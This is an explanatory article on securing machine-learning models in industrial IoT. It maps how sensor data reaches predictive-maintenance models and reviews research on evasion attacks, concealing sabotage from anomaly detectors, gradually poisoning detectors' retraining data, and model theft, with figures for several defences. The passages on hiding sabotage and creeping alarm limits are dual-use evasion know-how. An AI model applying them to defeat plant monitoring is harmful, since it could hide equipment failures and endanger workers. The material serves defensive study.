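# Securing AI models in the industrial Internet of Things: the attack surface and the gap in standards

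## How factory data reaches machine-learning models, and what a security standard would have to do

The Industrial Internet of Things (IIoT) consists of networked sensors, machines and controllers in industry. Software collects and analyses their data, and much of that analysis now relies on machine learning, in which a program called a model learns patterns from past readings and applies them to new ones. Factories use such models to predict when machines will fail, inspect products and detect faults. Someone who alters the readings, the training data or the model can make the predictions wrong, and someone who can query the model often enough may be able to copy it. Standards bodies have begun to publish AI security standards, but nobody has yet shown that following one of them makes a factory's model withstand attack.

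Factories run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), early OT systems stood alone and ran their own protocols on specialised hardware. Cheap Ethernet, internet protocols and wireless links have since replaced much of that equipment, and the systems are no longer isolated. Abdullahi and Lazarova-Molnar (2025), in *On the adoption and deployment of secure and privacy-preserving IIoT*, add that an ordinary network exposes workstations, servers and routers to attack, while a factory network also exposes robots, sensors, actuators and control systems, which communicate over a range of industrial protocols.

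### A motor, a bearing and a sensor

In an electric motor that drives a pump, the shaft turns in bearings that wear out. *BearingNAS* (2026) cites a historical estimate that bearings account for roughly 40–50% of failures in rotating equipment. A worn bearing changes how the motor vibrates, so a plant can fix a vibration sensor to the housing and train a model to recognise the change before the bearing fails.

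Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues (2026), in *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance*, describe a similar working installation on a rotary valve in a dairy pilot plant that used to replace the valve every year regardless of its condition. They mounted a small wireless sensor node on top of the rotor housing. Its accelerometer measured movement along three axes about 3,400 times a second, and the node's firmware turned each frame of 1,024 samples (about 0.3 seconds) into a frequency spectrum. The node also reported a few summary figures, including root-mean-square velocity in millimetres per second, a measure of how strongly the housing shakes. It sent its readings by Bluetooth, and a small computer inside the plant stored and analysed the data.

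That system does condition monitoring, which means it detects when a machine departs from its reference behaviour. Predicting that a bearing will fail in three weeks is harder and requires records of how machines behaved as they approached failure. Mhapsekar and colleagues reserve the word "prognostics" for this kind of prediction.

Their figures also suggest that an attacker might have to change very little. Engineers have no established criterion for a worn rotary valve, so the team labelled a record anomalous if its combined magnitude was 0.5 mm/s or less, reasoning that a running rotor always vibrates. The median record measured 0.508 mm/s, so a reduction of less than 2% would change its label to anomalous. The best model matched the rule's labels on all 258 test records.

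### The path through the plant

Engineers classify factory equipment using the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from level 0, the sensors and actuators, to level 5, the company's business network. Theodore Williams and a team at Purdue University published it in 1992. Mustard, in *Excerpt #2*, an extract from a book on industrial cybersecurity, stresses that the levels describe functions rather than locations, so moving an application to the cloud doesn't change its level. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, listed typical uses of AI at each level in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The table adds the motor to their scheme.

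| Purdue level | What belongs there | AI uses that CISA lists | The motor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data | Vibration sensor, gateway |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies on the spot | Motor controller; the finished model, if it runs beside the machine |
| 2 | Supervision of one line or cell | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators | Operator's screen |
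| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predictive maintenance from aggregated data; advice to operators | Historian; maintenance forecasts |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Analysis of OT data together with IT data; workflow optimisation | Cloud store, training |

The table places the gateway at level 0, following SANS, a security training organisation. The last row is a simplification because the levels are defined by function, and a maintenance forecast is a level 3 function even when a cloud server computes it.

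Readings can skip levels of the hierarchy. Mustard accepts a direct link from level 0 to level 3 for condition monitoring if the designers secure it, and Automation World's *Is the Purdue Model Still Relevant?* describes sensor data sent directly from level 0 to level 5. SANS notes that devices near the bottom have the most access to critical processes and the fewest protections of their own. They therefore depend on the defences above them, which a direct link to the cloud may bypass.

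Anyone who can reach the motor can attack the sensor, including an operator, a maintenance contractor or a visitor left alone for a few minutes. They can loosen the sensor's mounting, swap the device or shake it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the sensor correctly measures a vibration that doesn't reflect the motor's condition and sends the reading over a secure link.

The gateway connects a cluster of sensors to the servers that use their data, and it often processes the readings too. In *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge*, Boadu, Kyei and colleagues (2026) built a predictive-maintenance system on Amazon's cloud services in which the gateway runs the model. If the model finds an anomaly, the gateway forwards an alert immediately; otherwise it sends only the average of every ten readings. For 200 readings, this cut traffic to the cloud from 63.6 KB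 to 7.2 KB, and the model decided in 0.09 milliseconds, compared with 23.1 milliseconds for a round trip to the cloud. The gateway was a virtual machine in Amazon's own data centre and the sensor readings were synthetic, so a real factory link would be slower. An intruder on such a gateway could rewrite the readings of every sensor behind it, hold back alerts, and shift the averages that will later be used to train the next model. Weak login controls can make it easy to break in. BeyondMachines' *Critical Vulnerabilities Reported in PUSR USR-W610 Industrial IoT Devices* describes an end-of-life serial-to-wireless converter that lets administrators set a blank user name and password.

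The controller starts and stops the motor and holds its speed. In a typical layout from NIST's OT guide, it shares a local network with the historian, a database of time-stamped process data, and the workstation engineers use to program it. An intruder who takes over that workstation can change the motor's speed, which changes its vibration, or report a false speed so that normal vibration looks abnormal. The same intruder can also stop the motor, so conventional cybersecurity, the protection of devices, networks, software and accounts, has to address this threat whether or not the plant uses AI.

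An attack on the historian, which stores past sensor data, would be subtler. Process engineers, IT administrators and outside analysts may all have accounts on it. One of them, or someone who stole their password, could delete the record of rising vibration in the weeks before a past bearing failure. The deletion would change nothing in the plant that day, but the next training run would produce a model that had been given no examples of a failing bearing.

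The data goes from the historian, or directly from the gateway, to a cloud store, where the cloud provider and the firm that builds the model also gain access to it. They can both copy and change the data. CISA points out that process measurements, which used to be short-lived, may persist in statistical form inside a model trained on them.

The stored data is then used to train a model. Boadu and colleagues simulated 200 engines from first start to failure, which produced 48,755 readings, and labelled those from the last 30 cycles of each engine's life as anomalous. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, and it detected 91% of the anomalous readings in data not used for training. This process depends on files that somebody can edit. Changing the number 30 in the training script would change when the model raises the alarm, and a tampered software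 library or pre-trained component could have the same effect but be harder to notice.

The finished model then goes back to the gateway. In the same build, it is a 6.1 MB file with a small second file that rescales each reading before the model receives it. A script uploads both to a cloud storage bucket and registers them as a new version. The gateway fetches them with temporary credentials, verifies their integrity and starts the program. The integrity check can catch a file that changes after registration, but not a malicious file that an intruder with deployment rights has registered properly.

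The rescaling file also shows why security specialists distinguish an AI model from an AI system. The draft European standard prEN 18282, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), treats the model as one part of a system that also includes data processing and interfaces. An attacker who alters only the rescaling file causes the system to make wrong predictions without changing the model.

Some plants shorten the path the data takes. The dairy analyzes its data on site, so raw process data need not leave the premises and monitoring does not depend on a cloud connection. This removes the storage bucket and the outside accounts from the attack surface, but the sensor, the local computer and the training data remain part of it.

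### Four kinds of attack, and how much the attacker knows

Researchers sort these attacks by what the attacker tampers with and when. The most widely used terms come from NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

Evasion means altering a model's input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output. For the motor, an attacker could slightly change the vibration readings so that a failing bearing looks healthy. The altered input is called an adversarial example, which CEN/CENELEC define as an input that differs slightly from a typical one but causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour.

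Data poisoning means altering the training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. A crude example is deleting failure records from the historian. In a backdoor attack, which is more refined, the attacker plants a particular pattern in the training data so that the model later errs whenever that pattern appears in its input. This normally requires access to both the training data and the live readings. CEN/CENELEC also apply the term data poisoning to data that a system consults while in use, but it usually refers only to training data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, a survey of 101 studies, use poisoning for attacks during training and evasion for attacks after the model enters service.

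In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself or with a pre-trained component used to build it. NIST finds this most common in the supply chain, where a supplier of model technology may add malicious code, and in federated learning, where several sites train a shared model by sending in parameter updates instead of their raw data. Boadu and colleagues designed their delivery channel so that it could later serve federated learning too. That use would make each participating gateway a possible source of bad updates.

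A confidentiality attack extracts the model, its parameters or facts about its training data. NIST classifies these as privacy attacks. Kim and colleagues describe the usual method: the attacker sends the model many inputs, records its answers and uses them to infer the model's decision boundaries. For a bearing model, the theft itself may matter less than how the attacker uses the stolen model, since a good copy can be used to practise evasion attacks.

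NIST also lists attacks on availability, including inputs that make a model use unusual amounts of time or energy. These would presumably affect a gateway with little spare computing power sooner than a data centre.

How much harm an attacker can do depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and works by submitting inputs and watching outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters, or has data similar to the training data. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack to get around the filter or detector protecting the model.

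NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. That holds for a model behind a cloud service, but a factory may instead send the model to a gateway on the shop floor. Anyone who steals that gateway, or logs in with a blank password, may get the complete model file, including every threshold in its decision trees. A plant that uses such gateways would be unwise to assume that attackers don't know how its model works.

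### Guidance, standards and certificates

Documents on AI security differ in what they require. Guidance, such as the nine agencies' principles, only gives advice, and the principles' disclaimer states that every action under them is voluntary. Abdullahi and Lazarova-Molnar reviewed IIoT security guides from the main US, European and international bodies and judged them too high-level to apply to a particular system without substantial effort to turn them into specific rules. They also found no established, comprehensive framework for IIoT security.

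A requirements standard states what a product or organisation must do to comply, usually in sentences that use the word "shall". An assessor can check whether each requirement is met. Companies may ignore the standard unless a law or contract makes it binding.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of a law. Following it is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a company that does so is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, wrote prEN 18282 in response to such a request. In May 2026 it was still a draft, out for comment among their members, and it does not yet give a presumption of compliance.

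In certification, an independent body examines a product, system or organisation against a standard and issues a certificate if it passes. The certificate shows only that the standard's requirements were met. For example, a certificate for well-run network security does not show how a plant's bearing model responds to false readings.

### Four tests of a reliable standard

A plant manager who buys a predictive-maintenance system wants to know whether it will keep working when someone attacks it. The manager can learn this from a standard only if the standard meets four conditions. These are demanding, so a standard can reasonably fall short of one or two.

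Security standards for industrial AI have to cover both the model and the network, though not necessarily in one document. Network security keeps intruders out of the gateway and the historian, but it doesn't stop someone from shaking a sensor by hand. A robust model, in turn, is little use on a gateway that an intruder controls. CEN/CENELEC place conventional cybersecurity outside the scope of prEN 18282 and expect other standards to cover it. Someone then has to make sure that the two kinds of standard work together in a factory, and CISA observes that current international AI standards mostly focus on office IT.

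Each of its requirements needs an acceptance criterion, a measured result that the system must reach to pass. For the motor, a requirement might be that the model must still detect at least 85% of failing bearings when an attacker alters each vibration reading by up to 5%. "Protect the model against adversarial examples" can't be tested because it doesn't specify a result to measure. The numbers in the motor example are invented, and choosing real ones would be hard. The detector that Boadu and colleagues built missed 9% of anomalous readings with no attacker present, so any threshold has to account for the errors a model makes when it isn't under attack.

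A worked example in the agencies' guidance describes a generator whose owner wants 30 days' warning of a failure. It sets numerical targets for business performance (25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness) but none for how reliable the predictions must remain under manipulation. Its security requirement is that the data be protected and that the system log any access or change. The only risk it lists is that the owner replaces equipment too early, though a saboteur would presumably want the equipment replaced too late.

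Passing a security test also has to predict resistance to an attacker who knows the defence. Suppose a plant installs a filter that rejects any sudden jump in vibration. A tester who tries sudden jumps will find that the filter works, but an attacker who has read the manual will get past it by changing the readings a little each day. This condition is the hardest to meet because a model that resists every known attack may still be vulnerable to a new one. Modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs that a method is secure under stated conditions. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice.

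Finally, a plant with old equipment, real-time limits and safety duties has to be able to use the standard. According to NIST's OT guide, OT components last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office IT, and some systems last beyond 20. Many have no spare memory or computing power for added security functions, and some lack encryption or even password protection. A defence that runs three models and compares their answers might suit a data centre but be too demanding for the dairy's edge computer, which has 4 GB of memory. Mhapsekar and colleagues therefore had reason to measure the energy and memory that each candidate model used.

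Timing and safety narrow the choice further. A late answer from a model that takes part in control can be as bad as a wrong one, and NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. Mustard's rule for resilient design is that each level of a plant must be able to run without the levels above it, so the motor should keep turning, or stop safely, when the forecasting system fails or someone switches it off. Repairs can also be slow. An online retailer might retrain and replace its model within days of learning about a new attack, but a factory may have to test the new version with its supplier, validate the system again and schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Until then, the old model stays in service.

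## False sensor readings at the moment of decision

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran by changing how fast they spun. Meanwhile, it replayed readings recorded during normal operation, so the plant seemed to the operators to be running well. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes the attack as having two parts, one that slowed the centrifuges and another that falsified the reported readings to avoid detection.

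Stuxnet used false readings to deceive people and conventional alarms, and the same method can make a machine-learning model that reads the same data give a wrong answer. An attacker who knows how the model computes its answer can also reverse that answer by slightly changing genuine readings.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a model scores a machine's health by adding up 100 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.05. If an attacker can shift each input by at most 0.1, changing one input moves the score by only 0.005. Shifting all 100 in the same direction moves it by 0.1 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.5, which may be enough to cross the alarm threshold. Random errors of the same size, equally likely to be up or down, mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.05, a tenth as much. A model that copes well with noisy sensors can therefore still fail against an attacker.

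Real weights differ in size and sign, so to raise the score, the attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. The score then rises by the permitted shift multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values.

A neural network isn't linear, but over a small enough range it behaves roughly as if it were. Its gradient plays the part of the weights, because it gives, for each input, how fast the model's error would grow if that input rose a little. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used this to devise the fast gradient sign method for attacking image classifiers:

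x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original set of readings, y is the correct answer, and J is the loss function, which measures how wrong the model is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the readings is ∇ₓ J, and ε is the largest change allowed in any one reading. The formula uses only the sign of each gradient value, so it moves each reading up or down by ε, whichever increases the error.

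The gradient may change along the way, which makes a single large step inefficient. The basic iterative method takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling back any reading that has moved more than ε from its original value. Projected gradient descent, another common attack, works in much the same way.

Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters, so these are white-box attacks. An attacker who lacks the parameters can train a substitute model on similar data, use it to calculate the changes, and feed the altered inputs to the real model. Researchers call this transfer, and it works often enough to be a threat.

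### Forecasts of when an engine will fail

Early research on adversarial examples dealt mostly with images. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) applied both methods to forecasts of remaining useful life, the time left before a machine fails. Mode and Hoque trained one convolutional and two recurrent neural networks on simulated data from NASA, in which 21 sensors track turbofan engines as they wear out.

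The attacker in the main experiment knew the model's parameters and could change every sensor reading by up to 0.3 on a normalised scale. Without an attack, one of the recurrent networks had a root-mean-square error of 5.83 cycles over 37 engines. The single-step attack raised this to about 19 cycles, and the iterative attack, with 100 small steps, to about 32.

The attacks also transferred between networks. Mode and Hoque calculated changes on the convolutional network and fed them to the other recurrent network, whose error rose from 5.77 cycles to 12.23 with the single-step attack and 24.12 with the iterative one. An attacker could therefore roughly quadruple the second network's error without ever seeing its parameters. When the second network was attacked directly, its forecast for one engine hardly changed for the first 104 to 129 cycles, as if the engine weren't wearing.

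Mode and Hoque chose 0.3 to keep the altered readings inconspicuous, but they didn't check this with a detector or test any defences. Their attacker also had extensive access and could alter all the sensors at every cycle.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (2021) extended the idea to models that classify machines by condition. The fast gradient sign method misled these models too, including a decision tree at an ε of 0.03. A decision tree has no gradient, so the altered samples presumably came from another model. If so, a plant can't rely on a random forest's lack of a gradient for protection. The attack pushes readings that already lie near a decision boundary across it.

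A saboteur needs the forecast to be wrong in a particular direction, so a larger error doesn't necessarily help. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured both directions on the same NASA data with its own recurrent network. The attack could lower the predicted remaining life by a median of 67.0 cycles but raise it by only 8.8, so provoking needless maintenance was much easier than hiding a failing engine.

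A patient attacker could still make engines that were close to failure look safe, and did so in 22.1% of cases. Arunkumar and colleagues price a missed failure at $50,000 and an unnecessary service at $200, so even a modest rate of hidden failures would cost more than unnecessary servicing.

### Hiding sabotage in a water network

Erba and colleagues studied attackers who had already tampered with the physical process, as Stuxnet did, and wanted to hide the consequences from a detector. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that reproduces its own input. Trained on normal readings, it reproduces normal readings well and abnormal ones badly, and it raises an alarm when the average reproduction error exceeds a threshold.

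They tested two systems. One was a simulated water network with 43 sensor and actuator signals, and the other was a real testbed in Singapore, from which they used 82. In each, they compared three ways of hiding the sabotage:

- Replay sends readings from the same time of day on an earlier, normal day. It requires no knowledge of the detector.
- A white-box search finds the signal with the largest reproduction error and tries other values from its normal range. It repeats this, signal by signal, until the total error falls below the threshold.
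- A black-box method trains the attacker's own autoencoder on normal traffic and uses it to turn suspicious readings into plausible ones. It never queries the detector, since a failed attempt could set off the alarm.

The table gives the detector's recall, the share of sabotaged moments that it flagged. A lower figure means a more successful attacker.

| Signals the attacker changes | Method | Simulated network | Real testbed |
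|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | White-box search | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Black-box autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those of one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Those of one controller | White-box search | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Those of one controller | Black-box autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Replay hid almost everything when the attacker controlled every signal. With partial control it became unreliable, because old readings from some sensors contradicted live readings from the rest. For some sets of signals in the simulated network, replay triggered more alarms than no concealment did, until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 signals. But in the real testbed, replaying just three well-chosen signals lowered the detector's recall.

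The white-box search needed access to far fewer signals. It cut recall in the testbed from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing 4 of the 82. An attacker would have to know the detector's internals to use it, but the black-box method achieved much of the same reduction without that knowledge.

Erba and colleagues then ran the detector live on the testbed. It caught four of five acts of sabotage when they were not concealed, and none when the researchers concealed them with either of their two new methods. The black-box method produced each set of false readings in about 5 milliseconds, well within the 10 seconds between the system's samples. In this trial the simulated attacker controlled all the signals. The detector was also already fairly weak, missing about a third of the sabotaged moments in the recorded testbed data.

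Replay remains a problem for newer detectors. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors, from classical statistics to neural networks, on recorded data from a sodium test loop with 143 channels and a simulated chemical plant with 53. Blakely set the alarm thresholds to allow a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds. At the second of four severity levels, the best detector in each family flagged 0% of the replayed readings on both processes. The processes had produced these readings themselves, so the readings contained little that a detector would find abnormal.

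### Altered inspection images

For inspection cameras, the false readings are altered images, and research on adversarial examples began with images. In *Machine Beats Machine*, Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) worked with 1,194 pictures of a decorative shaver part from a Philips factory in the Netherlands. They altered some of the pictures with projected gradient descent and tried to build a model that would catch the altered ones before they reached the inspection model.

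A clustering algorithm, which groups pictures without being told which ones are altered, perfectly separated the altered pictures from the unaltered ones. Two models trained on labelled examples could barely tell them apart. This is odd, because Rožanec and colleagues say that a person can easily see the difference. They tested only one kind of attack and didn't report how often the altered pictures would have fooled the inspection model. The experiment shows that software can sometimes catch crude tampering, but a careful attacker would try to leave fainter traces.

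*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) describes a broader test of attacks and defences on visual inspection. Three of the defences cleaned each image before classification, by reducing the number of distinct pixel values, compressing the image as a JPEG or smoothing it. Each brought accuracy to 98% against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. All three failed against the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. They probably worked against DeepFool because it moves an image only just across the boundary between classes, so a little cleaning moves it back.

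The best defence in that test was adversarial training, which adds altered examples with correct labels to the training data. It can't be used with every model. Erba and colleagues point out that their autoencoder is trained only on data from normal operation, so a defender has no examples labelled "under attack" to add to.

### How a factory differs from a photograph

The sensors on a machine measure physically related quantities, whereas the pixels in a photograph can be altered independently. As a motor's bearing fails, for example, vibration rises, friction heats the housing, and the motor may draw more current. If an attacker hides only the rise in vibration, the temperature readings still show the motor running hot, with no apparent cause.

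Many published attacks ignore such links. The gradient formula changes each reading without keeping it consistent with the others, so the result may be a set of readings that no real machine could produce. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), which tests detectors for power grids, treats attacks of this kind as a bound on the damage a real attacker could do with changes of the same size, not as feasible manipulations of a grid. The large errors that Mode and Hoque found are best read the same way.

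*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) reports that the links between inputs give significant resistance to attack methods that ignore those links. But according to the research review in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), newer methods search only among physically consistent changes, because detectors reject inconsistent ones.

Blakely's comparison included a simple, physically consistent attack that moved related channels together so that the relations between them still held. On the sodium loop, the best classical detector flagged all the altered readings, while the best neural network flagged 2%. Another classical detector did no better than chance because it measures how fast readings change, and adding a constant amount to every reading doesn't affect that. Blakely didn't optimise any of these attacks against the detectors,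 so a determined attacker might do better.

Limited access is the other obstacle. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) models it on a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. The attacker controls only some of the channels and can only multiply their readings by a factor and add a constant. The detectors work from five summary figures per channel, including the mean and the maximum, and the researchers recalculate all five from the altered readings. The attacker therefore can't lower a channel's maximum alone, as someone who edited the detectors' inputs directly could.

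In the linear example, an attacker who controls 4 of the 100 inputs and shifts each by 0.1 moves the score by only 0.02. But the limit of 0.1 is a convention from image research, where changes are kept small so that people don't notice them. A compromised sensor node can report any value, and message authentication would confirm only that the node had sent it. If one reading moves by 10, it shifts the score by 0.5, as much as moving all 100 inputs by 0.1 each.

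A limit alarm, the obvious defense, flags values outside a sensor's normal range but misses altered readings that stay within it. Blakely tested one on the sodium loop against eight kinds of tampering. It raised no false alarms, but in the median case it flagged none of the altered readings at the three milder levels of severity and only 10.9% at the highest.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

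Arunkumar and colleagues tested several defences on the turbofan data, first against a fixed attack and then against one redesigned to get past each defence. The fixed attack added the same pattern of changes to every 30-cycle window of readings and lowered the forecasts by about 65 cycles. The table shows how often each attack made a healthy engine appear to need immediate maintenance.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
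|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Handing uncertain forecasts to a person | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Outlier detector on the readings | 0% | 50.4% |
| Physics check on the forecast | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The outlier detector, which measures how far a set of readings lies from normal data, stopped the fixed attack completely, so a buyer who saw only those results would choose it. But an attacker who knew the detector's threshold could stay just under it and still succeed about half the time. Adversarial training failed in a similar way.

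The physics check tests the forecast, not the readings. An engine with 80 cycles left should have about 79 left one cycle later, and its remaining life can't go up. The check compares each new forecast with the last 30 it accepted for the same engine, and it alerts a person if the forecast has risen or has fallen too fast. An attacker who knows the rule can still shift the forecast, but only as far as the rule's tolerance allows.

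That limit applies to each step, but an attacker can shift the forecast gradually over many steps, because each accepted forecast joins the history against which the check judges the next one. When Arunkumar and colleagues let an idealised attacker do this, the attacker triggered false alarms in 63.8% of healthy cases and needed as few as four cycles to bring a healthy engine's forecast down to the danger zone. An outlier detector that keeps no history presumably doesn't have this weakness, so the physics check's advantage over it could disappear against a gradual attack, although the two tests used different samples.

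They also tried changing the check to compare forecasts with the history as it stood at the last inspection. With an inspection every 25 cycles, the patient attacker's success rate fell to 48.0%. With one every 50 cycles, it was 65.5%, slightly higher than without the change, because the old history no longer matched the engine's condition.

This check takes 69 microseconds on one processor core, so a small computer on the shop floor could run it, and in normal operation it sent only 2.7% of cases to a person. But guaranteeing that it sends at most 5% on average requires records from at least 19 comparable machines, which a plant with one or two large pumps won't have. The check also works only for forecasts of remaining life. A model that only labels a reading normal or anomalous, like the one Boadu and colleagues built, can't give a physically impossible answer.

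All of these figures come from simulated engines, and a defence can perform better in simulation than on real equipment. When a sensor slowly drifted, the best neural detector in Blakely's comparison flagged every altered reading in the simulated chemical plant but only 10% on the real sodium loop. The two processes also differ in other ways, so simulation may not fully explain the gap.

An attacker may also exploit the physics check by triggering it deliberately. Arunkumar and colleagues altered sensor readings solely to set it off, and the monitor passed 96.1% of decisions to a person. Staff would know that something was wrong but would have to assess almost every engine themselves.

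## Corrupted training data, altered models and stolen models

A motor's normal vibration changes as its bearings wear in, its load changes or a mechanic replaces a part. A model trained on last year's readings then raises false alarms, so operators retrain it on recent data from the historian. If an attacker gets false readings into the historian before retraining, the new model learns them as normal and misses the fault the attacker wants to hide.

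### How an alarm limit creeps upwards

Suppose a monitor sets its alarm limit at the recent average vibration plus 0.6 mm/s. The average is 2.0 mm/s, so the limit is 2.6, and engineers regard 4.5 as a fault. An attacker who controls the sensor raises the reported average by 0.2 before each retraining. After n retrainings:

limit = 2.0 + 0.2n + 0.6

After ten rounds the limit is 4.6 mm/s, so a bearing vibrating at 4.5 mm/s no longer sets off the alarm. The earlier rounds don't set it off either, because each new average is 0.4 mm/s below the limit in force at the time.

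The usual defence is outlier filtering, which removes unusual readings before training. It fails here if the filter compares readings with the current limit, since the attack moves that limit. A filter that compares new data with the original average works better. If it rejects any average more than 1.0 above the original 2.0, the limit can't rise past 3.6. But it would also reject legitimate data after the plant gave the motor a heavier load, so someone would have to inspect the motor.

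Data provenance, a record of which device produced each reading and who has changed it since, would expose an edit in the historian but not a sensor that reported false values from the start.

### Slow poisoning of a water plant's detector

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) tests gradual poisoning attacks on data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. In one scenario, the attacker falsely reports that a tank is nearly empty, so the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. An autoencoder that monitors the plant would normally flag the false reading, so the attacker first corrupts its training data over successive rounds of retraining until it accepts the reading as normal.

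The attacker controls a single sensor, and the controller receives the same false values as the detector. The plant retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so the poison has to pass as normal too. In the attacker's favour, Kravchik and colleagues assume complete knowledge of the detector, including its parameters and retraining schedule. They write the attacker's task as one optimisation inside another:

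choose P to minimise L(A, w*), where w* minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

D is the plant's own data, P is the poison and A is the set of readings during the planned sabotage. L measures how badly the detector reproduces the data it receives, w is the detector's parameters, and w* is their values after training. The attacker looks for poison that lets the trained detector reproduce the sabotage readings accurately, without either the poison or normal data raising an alarm.

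They solved this in two ways. Back-gradient optimisation works backwards through the training steps to calculate how a change in the poison would alter the finished detector. Interpolation, which is much simpler, tries a signal halfway between the current false signal and the target. If that would raise an alarm, it takes a smaller step. It then continues from the new position after retraining.

Kravchik and colleagues tried both methods on seven kinds of sabotage. When the detector examined two readings at a time, interpolation succeeded in all seven cases and needed 1 to 11 poisoned sequences. When it examined 30 at a time, interpolation succeeded in six cases and needed 5 to 39 sequences, while back-gradient optimisation succeeded in four cases.

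Longer sequences therefore slow the attacker down and reduce detection performance only slightly. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with sequences of 40. Lowering the alarm threshold also helped, and on this dataset the threshold could drop to a quarter of its default before false alarms appeared.

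The most promising defence was to run two detectors with different sequence lengths side by side. On an artificial signal, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to defeat one detector alone and 5 to defeat the other, but needed 62, more than six times the original training data, to defeat both.

With unlimited time, though, the attacker could make the detector accept almost any false value on the artificial signal, up to a cap built into the network's output. Kravchik and colleagues consider very long attacks impractical, because natural changes in the process undo the poisoning and operators may notice. An earlier paper, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik, 2020), concluded that such detectors resist poisoning better than image or malware classifiers. Kravchik and colleagues had no access to the water plant and simulated the sabotage by altering recordings of normal operation, so nobody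 knows how its operators would have reacted.

### Attack records that pass as normal

Poisoned data can also enter all at once, when an intruder edits the historian or an engineer exports the wrong time window. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added records of real attacks to SWaT's normal training data and retrained 11 detectors. The added records equalled 1% to 10% of the clean data. The table shows six of the detectors.

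| Detector | What it compares a reading with | F1, clean training data | Largest loss of F1 | Attack data missed, clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Its own reproduction of a sequence | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training points | 0.88 | 0.66 | 14% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training point | 0.85 | 0.65 | 23% |
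| One-class SVM | A boundary around the normal data | 0.81 | 0.07 | 29% |
| PCA | Main patterns of variation in all the data | 0.81 | 0.05 | 31% |
| Isolation forest | Random splits of the data | 0.73 | 0.00 | 42% |

Adding random attack records equal to 1% of the clean data to the training set halved the F1 score of the LSTM autoencoder and cut the scores of both neighbour-based detectors by more than half. A neighbour-based detector compares each new record with the closest training points, so it will classify an attack as normal if a few similar attacks are among them. PCA summarises the whole dataset, so a small share of bad records hardly affects it.

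A buyer who chose by accuracy on clean data would have picked one of the detectors more vulnerable to poisoning. The more resistant detectors miss more attack data even without poisoning. Isolation forest performed no worse after poisoning, but it missed 42% of the attack data beforehand.

PCA performed well, but it may not do so against a more skilled attacker. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier research in which purpose-built poison distorted PCA detectors in particular. They used cruder poison themselves, either existing attack records or, in a separate test that did little harm, random noise added to some of the normal records. They also set every alarm threshold with clean, labelled data. In a plant, that data would probably come from the same historian that the intruder had altered.

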